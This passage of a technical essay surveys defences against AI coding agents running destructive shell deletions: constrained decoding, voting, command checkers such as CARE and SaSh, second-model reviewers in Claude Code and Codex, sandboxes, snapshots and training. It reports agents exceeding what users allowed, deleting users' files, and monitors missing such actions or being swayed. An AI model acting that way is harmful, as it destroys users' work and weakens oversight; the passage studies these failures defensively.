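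*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct probability of each token v:

p(v | text so far, valid ending) = p(v | text so far) × h(text so far + v) / h(text so far)

Here h is the chance that the unconstrained model would finish with a valid command. It is 0.01 after ` /srv/` and 0.505 before it (0.5 for ending the command immediately and 0.005 for `/srv/old`). The correct probability of ` /srv/` is therefore 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.505, or about 1%, compared with 50% under masking.

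Grammar-aligned decoding (2024) is designed to draw tokens from this corrected distribution. Because h depends on every possible way of finishing the text, the software has to estimate it in practice. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to fit the grammar, which improved constrained greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks.

### Limiting a command to permitted paths

Constraining paths as well as syntax could prevent both the stray `~/` and the high-probability choice of `~/data`. If the user names three folders, the completion engine could block everything else after `rm -rf`, even a path to which the model assigns 90% probability. The engine would need to identify which parts of a command are paths. The parser in *NL2CMD* (2023) already separates Bash commands into programs, options and values, and labels the values as files, folders, paths or other types.

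*Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that guards against malicious instructions rather than single-token errors. It uses a different kind of model, the diffusion language model, which drafts a whole passage and refines it in several rounds. In each round, the software restricts tool names and sensitive arguments to values that a policy allows. If the user asks the agent to share a report with Alice, the policy can exclude every other recipient, so malicious instructions hidden in a document can't make the agent send the report to anyone else.

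No attack succeeded when the researchers supplied correct policies. When they had language models choose policies from the user's instructions, the protection depended on the models choosing the right ones. A list of permitted paths has the same weakness if the agent writes it. An agent that believes `~/data` is temporary may add it to the list.

Developers can do something similar with an ordinary JSON schema by giving the agent a separate deletion tool whose `path` field accepts only the permitted folders. This helps only if the agent can't also delete files through the shell or with a script it writes.

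In a general shell tool, the constraint applies to the text before Bash expands it. A path that looks permitted, such as `"$OUT"/*`, can refer to the whole disk if `OUT` is empty, and `tests/` refers to a different folder once the working directory changes. The developer could forbid variables and wildcards in deletions, but many legitimate clean-up commands use them.

### Comparing several samples

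An unlucky token draw is unlikely to happen twice in the same place, so an agent can write a command several times before running it and use the version that wins a vote. Under one voting rule, the agent keeps drawing new versions until one is k votes ahead of every other.

To calculate how often this rule fails, assume that there are only two possible versions, one right and one wrong, and that each vote is independently right with probability p. If the right version wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes. A particular sequence of such votes has this probability:

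p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

Changing every right vote to a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong version wins by k. Its probability is:

(1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w

The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever the value of w. The right version is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of them eventually wins, so the two chances add up to 1:

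P(wrong version wins) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If each vote is right 99% of the time and k is 3, the chance of error is 1/(1 + 99³), or about one in a million. The first three votes usually agree, so a decision takes 3.06 votes on average.

Voting works only if the generated commands can differ. Greedy decoding would normally produce the same command each time, so three matching votes would be no better than one. The software should also compare what the commands delete rather than their wording, because `rm -rf tests plan` and `rm -rf plan/ tests/` normally remove the same two folders.

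It also matters how much of the agent's work each vote repeats. In an earlier example, the agent miscopied a date into its plan and then used the wrong date in the command. Resampling only the command would repeat the error, since the faulty plan would still be in the context. Resampling the plan along with each command would give the model a chance to copy the date correctly.

### A million steps without an error

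*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this voting rule to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models had previously managed only five or six disks reliably when they had to solve the whole puzzle at once.

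The researchers made a separate request for each move to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. Because the prompts left out the rest of the history, the context couldn't keep growing or fill up with old mistakes.

A formula for the whole task helped them choose k:

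P(all s steps correct) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If each vote were correct with probability p = 0.99, requiring a lead of k = 3 votes would give only about a 34% chance of finishing without an error, because each of the million steps would have about a one-in-a-million chance of error. Raising k to 4 would increase the chance of finishing without an error to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few additional votes per step. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for k = 3 to give an estimated 95% chance of success.

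The system completed every move correctly. Most moves needed only the first three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. The model received each peg's disks as a list from bottom to top. In wrong answers to this step, it read one of the lists from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13 onto disk 14, which was at the bottom of a pile of 11 disks.

The wrong votes at that step were split between two answers because the model described the position after the illegal move in two ways. A split like this makes it easier for the right answer to win. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that, when the most common answer wins, merging different wrong answers can never improve accuracy. When an agent has mistaken `~/data` for a temporary folder, the wrong votes are likely to all be for that path.

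The experiment shows that voting can almost eliminate occasional mistakes in carrying out a known procedure. But an agent cleaning up a project usually hasn't been given the correct strategy and has to work out which files are disposable.

### Errors that every sample shares

The voting formula assumes that errors are independent, but Meyerson and colleagues found that theirs weren't fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. These double errors were much more common when the system accepted very long answers, and more common still when it repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced them.

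A false belief in the context affects every vote. If each version of the command includes `~/data` with probability 0.9, then p, the chance of a correct vote, is 0.1. With k = 3, voting raises the chance of the deletion from 90% to about 99.9%.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this problem as a shared failure that changes every voter's error rate at once. An invented example uses the same idea to show how much voting can help an agent. One deletion in 10,000 involves a false belief that makes each vote wrong 90% of the time, and otherwise each vote is wrong 1% of the time.

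| Required lead | Error rate without false beliefs | Error rate with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | 1 in 99 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | 1 in 4,980 |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,300 | 1 in 9,911 |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Requiring a lead of three votes, instead of taking a single vote, removes almost all the random errors. Extra votes beyond that remove almost no more errors, because those that remain come from the one deletion in 10,000 where most votes are wrong.

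A model can give very similar answers when it is run repeatedly. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not statistically detectably change the error rate for the group the models represented worst.

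Using different models doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

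The loss of information is easier to see as an effective number of voters. If n voters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models that judged other models' answers, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was 0.56 for the most accurate leading models, and at that level ten judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Mixing leading models with open-weight ones gave the best results of the combinations tested.

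Those studies involve predictions, law and judging, so their figures don't apply directly to deletions, but they suggest that a developer should vary what the voters read. Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt. An agent could also base some votes on the user's original request and a new listing of the disk, leaving out the plan that might contain the mistake. This wouldn't help if the request or the listing was misleading.

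### Pausing when the model is uncertain

Instead of voting on every deletion, the software could pause only when the model seems unsure of an argument. It would hold the command while the agent listed the folder again or asked the user. One simple version pauses if the model gave the chosen token a probability below 5%. These invented cases show what it would catch:

| Wrong argument | Probability when chosen | Pause? |
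|---|---|---|
| A stray ` ~/` | 0.1% | Yes |
| A digit copied from a similar path | 3% | Yes |
| An extra folder after a vague request | 20% | No |
| ` ~/data`, which the plan calls temporary | 90% | No |

Raising the threshold to 25% would catch the extra folder but cause more unnecessary pauses. A threshold of 95% would also catch `~/data`, but it would interrupt a correct command whose ending had a probability of 90%. A low probability can be harmless, for example when the model splits its probability between `plan` and `plan/`.

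The test should use the probability of the token the software drew, because a rule that paused only at high entropy would miss the stray ` ~/`.

A model that reasons before acting can also choose the wrong folder before it starts writing the command. It might be uncertain between two releases while reasoning, pick the wrong one, and then copy that path into the command with a probability of 99%. Checking only the command's arguments would miss the earlier uncertainty, so the software would need to examine the point in the reasoning where the model chose the release.

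Outside developers often can't build this kind of check. For GPT-6 models with reasoning turned on, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings and any request for token probabilities. The company that runs a model could still use the probabilities internally.

Developers without that access can look for other signs of a likely error. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, about 10% of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter answers. An agent could pause if its reasoning about a simple deletion became unusually long, or if several samples disagreed about what to delete. An agent following this rule would have paused at step 10,241 long before the 18th vote.

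Agreement can still be misleading. If the model gives the wrong path a probability of 90%, three independent samples will all contain it 73% of the time. At 98%, this rises to 94%. In each of these cases, the agent will delete the folder without pausing.

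## Checking commands before they run and limiting what they can reach

The harness receives a command before the shell does, however confident the model is in it, so it can have a program, a second model or the user check the command. It can also limit which files the command can touch. Unlike a check, this limit works even when nobody recognises the mistake, so it also covers wrong commands that look reasonable.

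### Checking shell code without running it

ShellCheck is the standard tool for finding mistakes in shell scripts, and more than 60% of popular shell projects on GitHub use it. It looks for suspicious patterns, such as a variable without quotation marks or an `rm` command with a slash after a variable. For the line that emptied Steam users' disks, it now suggests replacing `$STEAMROOT` with `${STEAMROOT:?}`, as Lazarek, Jung and colleagues explain in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (2025). This change would have prevented the deletion because it stops the script if the variable is unset or empty. `set -u` would not have prevented it, because it only catches unset variables.

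ShellCheck's developers added that rule after the Steam bug, and another after Bumblebee's stray space. But ShellCheck matches patterns in a script rather than working out what the script will do. Lazarek and colleagues wrote two repairs for the Steam script that differ by one character. The first uses `!=` to delete the folder's contents only if the folder isn't the top of the disk, while the second uses `=` and so deletes them only if it is. ShellCheck didn't identify the first as safe or the second as disastrous.

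Michael Greenberg of the Stevens Institute of Technology and researchers at several other universities then built SaSh, which predicts a script's effects before it runs. It uses symbolic execution, meaning that it follows the script with placeholders that stand for every value a variable could have. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, work through the Steam script:

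1. SaSh doesn't know how the user will start the script, so it treats the script's path as an unknown piece of text.
2. `cd` could succeed or fail, so SaSh follows both possibilities.
3. If `cd` succeeds, `STEAMROOT` holds a folder's path. If it fails, `STEAMROOT` is empty.
4. In the second case, the deletion applies to `/*`. SaSh confirms that this case can really occur and reports the line, along with the empty variable that caused the problem.

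SaSh found the bug in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds and gave no such warning about the repaired version. It found 115 of the 116 known bugs in 61 faulty scripts, 97 of them within a second, and raised no false alarms about the corrected bugs. ShellCheck found 42. SaSh also found 70 new bugs in open-source projects.

The one bug SaSh missed was in a Debian script that, with a certain option, prints a list and then deletes the folder the user named. SaSh doesn't report this kind of deletion by default because deleting a folder that the user names is often the whole purpose of a script.

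That limit matters for agents. SaSh would probably flag the December 2025 command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, because it treats home directories as critical and its developers give `rm -rf "$HOME"` as an example of a deletion to report. It would have no basis for flagging `rm -rf ./build ~/data`, because only the user's request shows that `~/data` doesn't belong there. The researchers also tested SaSh on scripts, where earlier lines set the variables. An agent may set a variable in one tool call and use it in another, so the harness would have to supply the current values.

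### Scoring a command in two milliseconds

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage checker for agents that evaluates each command just before the shell receives it.

The first stage puts the command into a standard form. If the agent wrote `sh -c "rm -rf old"`, for example, the later stages examine the `rm` command inside. The December command is already simple, so this stage doesn't change it.

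The second stage gives the command four scores from 0 to 1:

- **Structure** covers features such as feeding a download straight into a shell. The December command has none, so it scores 0.
- **Meaning** depends on the program and its options. Listing files scores 0, copying them 0.15, and erasing a disk 1.
- **Path** depends on where the command acts. Changing a file in the current folder scores 0, and deleting `/usr` scores 1.
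- **Pattern** depends on whether the command matches any of 139 known risky patterns, 19 of which are for destructive commands.

CARE then combines the scores:

total = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

It allows a command with a total below 0.15, denies one at 0.35 or above, and issues a warning for anything in between.

The third stage decides what to do with commands that drew a warning. CARE denies the command immediately if the evidence is strong, for instance if the command belongs to a high-risk class and has a meaning score of at least 0.7, or if it changes a protected system path. Otherwise it sends the command to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with instructions to answer "dangerous" when in doubt.

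The result for the December command depends on two details. In a worked example, CARE gives `rm -rf /var/log/*` a meaning score of 0.95, but it might score `rm` lower when the targets are ordinary folders. And the examples of protected paths include `/`, `/etc` and SSH keys, but not an ordinary home directory. If no pattern matches, these are three possible outcomes:

| Assumption | Meaning | Path | Total | Result |
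|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every `rm -rf` counts as destructive | 0.95 | 0 | 0.285 | Warning, then denied |
| `rm` counts as an ordinary change, and the home directory is unprotected | 0.15 | 0 | 0.045 | Allowed |
| `rm` counts as an ordinary change, and the home directory is protected | 0.15 | 1 | 0.345 | Warning, then denied |

In the first row, CARE would also deny the correct command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/`, which deletes only what the user wanted, because it would get the same total as the faulty one. CARE stops the faulty command and allows the correct one only in the third row, so a developer worried about slips should start with the list of protected paths.

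#### How well it works

The main test used 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous. F1 combines the share of dangerous commands that a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct:

| Checker | F1 | Dangerous commands caught | False alarms on safe commands | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 85.64% | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |
| CARE without the language model | 84.99% | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
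| Language model judging every command | 73.09% | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer (fixed rules) | 72.62% | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| Granite Guardian (IBM's safety model) | 65.58% | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| 22 simple text patterns | 29.46% | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |

CARE sent only 23 of the 549 commands to its language model, which reversed three warnings, all about harmless file transfers. The slowest checker in the full comparison took less than half a second per command, which is short compared with the time a large model may take to write one.

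Most of the dangerous commands came from collections of attacks, such as stealing passwords or installing hidden software. Only 26 were categorized as destructive, and CARE caught 23 of them (88.5%). That is encouraging, but with so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%.

An attack is usually dangerous whoever runs it, but a slip can be an ordinary command with the wrong target. CARE has access to the command and some facts about the disk, but not to the user's request or the conversation. It therefore has a good chance of catching a slip that hits a system folder, but almost no chance of catching one where the agent miscopies the date in `/srv/app/releases/2026-11-03/cache`. The correct and incorrect dates both give a valid path to a cache, and the command doesn't show which one the user meant.

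False alarms may also be more common for deletions than the main test suggests. Three further tests used safe commands from a collection in which almost a third contained dangerous-looking parts, such as a temporary-file search ending in `rm`. CARE's false-alarm rate in those tests was 8–13%.

### Review by a second model

A language model that reads the user's request can detect that `~/` wasn't in it. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model this way, in place of the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Shell commands and changes outside the project go to the second model, a version of Claude that acts as a classifier and allows or blocks them.

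The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, erring on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, it goes over the same information again and reasons before answering. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first step alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. The second step also raised the share of harmful actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user allowed. With so few examples, the true rate behind the 17% could also plausibly be 10% or 30%.

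In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A slip such as `~/` should be easier to catch than these errors, because a request to delete three project folders doesn't imply permission to delete a home directory, but the test results don't list such slips separately.

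The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier can compare a path in a command with one the user typed, but not with one the agent copied from a folder listing, because it doesn't receive the listing. Anthropic has since addressed one such case by giving the classifier the state of a Git project before a command that could discard unsaved work.

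Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can change. With auto-review, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, a second agent reviews a command only when Codex asks to run it outside the sandbox. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

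The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, and it approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of ordinary use. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it typically receives the results of earlier commands, according to OpenAI's documentation, so it might catch a path that doesn't match an earlier listing. But it doesn't review deletions inside the sandbox, such as when the agent deletes `docs/` instead of `data/` in the user's own project.

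These figures come from the companies that sell the products. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with less favourable results, which used 128 scenarios such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions the testers considered unauthorised. Some unauthorised actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70.3% of those that did. The testers varied how specific each request was and how much damage a wrong action could do, and another Claude model did most of the labelling. The gap between the 17% and 70% miss rates shows how much the result depends on which cases are chosen and who decides what the user allowed.

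### Asking the user

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the high rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped reading the prompts. To test whether they had, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command.

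The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on their own computers and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. But the difference is very large, and the decline fits the Antigravity user's description of getting into the habit of clicking "approve".

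Adding a person after the classifier would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 if they had caught these at the same rate as dangerous commands overall. The commands the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to spot.

Users do read some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. A plan is short, written in plain language, and appears before the work starts. Users who review a plan can catch a misjudgement such as "delete `~/data`, which is temporary", but not a slip, because a slip departs from the plan. The harness could have the user approve a list of folders as part of the plan, then refuse any deletion outside that list. This would extend the benefit of the plain-language confirmations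 in *SABER* without asking the user about every command.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`, even though a Python script can delete files just as `rm` can.

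### How many alarms are real

Suppose one command in 100,000 is destructive. The share of alarms that are real depends on this rate, p, the share of destructive commands that the checker catches, d, and its false-alarm rate on safe commands, f:

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Ten million commands would include 100 destructive ones. With the published rates, the three checkers would produce these alarms:

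| Checker | Destructive commands caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 76 | 91,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 83 | 40,000 | 1 in 480 |
| Codex's auto-review | 90 | 7,000 | 1 in 80 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because each company or team used its own test cases. The last row also relies on the assumptions that the agent asks to run every destructive command outside the sandbox and that all the refusals in OpenAI's 10,000-action example were false alarms.

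If one command in 100,000 is dangerous, nearly every alarm from all three checkers would be false, even though they rarely raise one. Liu and colleagues give an example in which one command in 100 is dangerous, and almost half of CARE's alarms would then be real, with the same error rates. At one in 100,000, CARE would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 130,000 for half of its alarms to be real.

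Checking only deletions would raise the share of alarms that are real. If one command in 100 is a deletion, and all the destructive commands are deletions, one deletion in 1,000 is destructive. With CARE's 0.91% false-alarm rate, about one alarm in 13 would be real. But if the false-alarm rate for deletions is closer to 10%, as the tests with dangerous-looking commands suggest it might be, one alarm in 130 would be real.

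How the harness responds to an alarm therefore matters as much as the error rates. If it interrupts a person each time, they will learn from hundreds of false alarms to click "approve". Even someone who read every command would be discouraged, because at 100 commands a day they would see a destructive one only about once in four years of work. If the harness instead returns the refusal to the agent, a false alarm only means that the agent has to try again. Auto mode does this, and involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. An agent that wrote `~/` by chance would almost certainly leave it out on the second attempt.

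### Previewing what a command will delete

A preview can show a command's actual effects, which a checker has to predict. Greenberg's group also built `try`, a Linux program that runs a command on a temporary layer over the real disk. The command can read the user's files as usual, but its changes go into the layer. `try` then lists the changes and lets the user apply or discard them.

In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe a model that writes a script to clean up a folder, with the same fault as Steam's script. Under `try`, the script appears to delete `/home`, `/etc` and everything else the user can write to, but the real files stay untouched unless the user approves the deletions.

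A preview also reveals unexpected shell behavior, because the real shell expands the command. For `HOME=/tmp/t rm -rf "$HOME"`, the list of files to be deleted would show the user's documents, not a temporary folder. A preview would also show the effect of an empty variable or a misplaced `-delete`.

Some programs have their own previews. `git clean -n`, for example, lists the files that `git clean` would delete. After the preview, the agent has to write the command again to run it, and may introduce an error that wasn't in the first version. `try` avoids this problem by applying the changes it has already recorded.

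A person may not read a list of 20,000 files any more carefully than a command. A program can compare the list with the folders the user allowed and show only the files outside them. For the December command, it would show almost everything in the home directory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a system that similarly holds back an agent's file changes and gives each agent its own view when several share a project.

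### Sandboxes limited to the workspace

A sandbox limits what a command can reach without requiring a judgement about the command. By default, Codex lets commands change files only in the current workspace and gives them no network access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The operating system enforces the file limit when a program tries to change a file, after the shell has expanded every variable and wildcard. The limit therefore applies whether a wrong path came from an unlikely token, a false belief or a quoting error.

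The July 2026 deletions that OpenAI investigated most often happened without this protection.

The limit doesn't protect the workspace itself. Suppose a user's project is in `~/project`, and an agent in a sandbox runs `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The operating system refuses to delete the documents and photographs elsewhere in the home directory. But `rm` still goes through every folder it can open, including `~/project`, where it has permission to delete files, so the user may lose the whole project.

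A wrong command can destroy more when the agent can write to more folders. The sample settings in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* require its staff to use a sandbox but add the whole `~/development` folder to the places where commands can write. The agent then asks for permission much less often, but while working on one project it could delete another. Giving the agent a separate copy of a single project is safer, as long as someone checks the copy before it replaces the original.

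Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Codex users can approve running it outside, which is often necessary for installing software or downloading a file. The more often an agent has to ask for approval, the more the user's safety depends on the reviewer, or on a user who may click "approve" out of habit.

### Moving files to a bin

The harness can also replace permanent deletion with a tool that moves files to a bin, as a desktop file manager does. A move within the same disk is almost instant because the computer updates only the record of each file's location and doesn't copy its contents. The user can restore a wrongly deleted folder days later.

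If the bin is inside the home directory, the tool can't move the home directory into it, because a folder can't contain itself, so the faulty part of the December command would fail. Moving the wrong system folder could still stop programs from working until someone put it back.

A bin doesn't free any space until someone empties it. An agent whose task is to clear a full disk has a good reason to empty it, so emptying should require a separate permission or happen automatically after a fixed period. The bin also protects only files deleted through the tool. A script that calls `rm` or a command that overwrites a file without deleting it bypasses the bin.

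A user of Google's Antigravity reported an accident of that second kind. The agent ran a Python command that was supposed to read each source file, change the text and write it back, but the command opened each file for writing first, which emptied it before it could be read. About 54 files lost their contents, according to _Z11 in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*. Antigravity's Undo button had no visible effect. Git restored the last recorded version but not the work since then. A Google representative couldn't reproduce the problem, so the cause of the Undo failure is unknown.

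### Snapshots and transactions

A snapshot records the state of the disk at one moment, so it protects against overwriting as well as deletion. Most snapshot systems use copy-on-write, which means the snapshot and the live disk share the same data at first, and the system stores an old version separately only when something changes. This makes taking a snapshot quick, even on a large disk.

In the earlier calculation of recovery, only a check before the command could raise r, the fraction of errors that an agent recovers from. If a snapshot was taken just before the command, discovering the error afterward can raise r too.

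How much snapshots slow an agent down depends on what the system saves. *Planarian* (2026) took a snapshot after every tool call. This added 1% to the running time of nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20% for a system that saved a full copy of the agent's environment each time. On tasks that involved building and configuring software, it added less than 3%, compared with 59% for the full copies. Fast snapshots can finish while the model is still writing its next command, so they barely delay the work.

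An earlier system, described in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), added 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds, to the time each operation took. That delay would be irritating in an interactive session, but it is worth accepting for an agent that works overnight if it makes it possible to recover a year's measurements.

Another approach is to group several tool calls into a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole or leaves no changes behind. In *Cordon* (2026), undoing a failed transaction took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. Transactions also reduced the model's token use by 23.6–28.4%, because the software stopped unsafe runs sooner.

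Restoring files doesn't restore the information a running program keeps in memory, as *DeltaBox* (2026) points out. If an agent's Bash process stays open between calls, its variables and current folder remain as they were after the mistake, so the agent might repeat the deletion with the same faulty variable. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine includes the memory but takes 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds, compared with 10–100 milliseconds for common file snapshots.

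Some systems also don't restore everything. *AgentRewind* (2026) doesn't restore empty folders, most file permissions, or the Git history at the top level of the workspace. If an agent damaged that history, a restore would return the files to their earlier state but leave the record of previous versions damaged. Developers should test a restore before they rely on it, preferably on a project like their users'.

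The snapshots have to be stored where the agent can't delete them. The Steam bug erased a user's backup drive along with the original files because the script could write to both. Users may not notice a missing folder for weeks, and restoring the whole disk would then discard the good work done since the snapshot. They therefore need to be able to restore a single folder from an old snapshot.

### Databases and other remote systems

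A local snapshot can't undo an action on another computer. If an agent deletes a table from a company's database, restoring the agent's own disk won't bring the table back. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* notes that snapshots also can't undo sent emails or requests to cloud services.

The harness can reverse some actions by issuing an opposite command. If an agent starts a rented computer by mistake, the harness can shut it down. But restoring a deleted customer record requires a copy, which the harness would have to make before the deletion or the database would have to keep.

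Many databases can hold a group of changes in a transaction until the user confirms them, much as `try` does for files. Where that isn't practical, the developer can give the agent an account that can read records but not delete them. Backups need to be kept under an account the agent doesn't use, or a single wrong command could remove both the database and its backups.

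## Training models to avoid destructive commands

Training can make a model less likely to write a bad command, whereas checks and backups deal with the command after the model has written it. But training works by correcting errors the model makes during training, and the most destructive errors rarely occur then.

### Learning from correct histories

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in existing text. During this training, it always sees the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. In use, it has to continue from its own output. If an agent writes a wrong path at step 10, it does the rest of the task from a situation it may rarely have seen in training. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and it may be one cause of self-conditioning.

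The theory of imitation learning, which studies systems that copy an expert, shows how much harm the mismatch can do. Suppose a system errs with probability ε at each step as long as it has made no earlier error. After its first error it is lost, and gets every remaining step of a T-step task wrong. The first error falls on step t with probability at most ε and spoils T − t + 1 steps, so:

expected wrong steps ≤ Σ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

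The sum runs from t = 1 to T. Researchers usually give the bound in the looser form εT². Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the bound. If ε is one in 100,000 and the task has 1,000 steps, the sum is about 5, so the expected number of wrong steps could be that high, compared with 0.01 if each error spoiled only one step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

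1. Train the system on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the system act, and record the situations it gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the system, and repeat.

In a kart-racing game, a system trained only to copy a human's driving kept falling off the track, and more demonstrations didn't help because they rarely included a kart in trouble. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the system stopped falling off.

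DAgger's bound is proportional to uTε, where u is the most harm one wrong step can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A kart that has drifted towards the edge can steer back, so u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If an agent deletes the only copy of a year's measurements, no expert can recover them, so u is as large as the harm from losing them. DAgger could still teach an agent to run `pwd`, which prints the current folder, after a failed `cd`. That would prevent some deletions, but someone would have to supply the right command for every situation the agent reached.

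Scheduled sampling (2015), by Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, needs no expert. During training, the software replaces some of the correct earlier tokens with the model's own predictions, increasingly often as training goes on. The method improved image captions, but the target at each position is still the token from the original text, which may not fit after a replacement. For example, if the training text is `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/` and the software replaces `tests/` with the model's prediction, `patches/`, the next target is still `patches/`, so the model learns to name the same folder twice. Huszár (2015) showed that this objective can lead a model to learn the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data.

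More recent theory suggests that exposure bias is a smaller problem than the T² bound implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra analysed ordinary imitation with the −ln p penalty that language models use. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved a bound of this form:

lost reward ≤ constant × R × ln(N/δ) / n

R is the highest total reward a task can give, n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The task's length, T, affects the bound only through R and N. If each correct step earns one point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, but if the only reward is one point for finishing, the bound needn't grow with T.

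N stays the same for longer tasks if the system uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. A system with separate parameters for each step would have more to learn in a longer task, and the T² growth could return. Foster and colleagues also proved that methods like DAgger can't improve on ordinary imitation in general without further assumptions.

This result is reassuring about long tasks but less so about very harmful errors, because R has to cover the whole range of outcomes. If one deletion counts as much as a million ordinary steps, the bound is correspondingly loose unless there are far more demonstrations.

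### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, the model carries out the whole task itself. Each complete run, or rollout, gets a reward, and training raises the probability of the tokens in high-reward rollouts and lowers the probability of those in low-reward ones. Because the rollouts include the model's own mistakes, it can learn to recover from them. But training usually maximizes the average reward, and an error that occurs once in a million rollouts barely changes that average.

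Let p be the probability of a harmful token and c the reward the model loses by choosing it. The effect of a small change in the token's logit, z, is:

∂(average reward)/∂z = −p(1 − p)c

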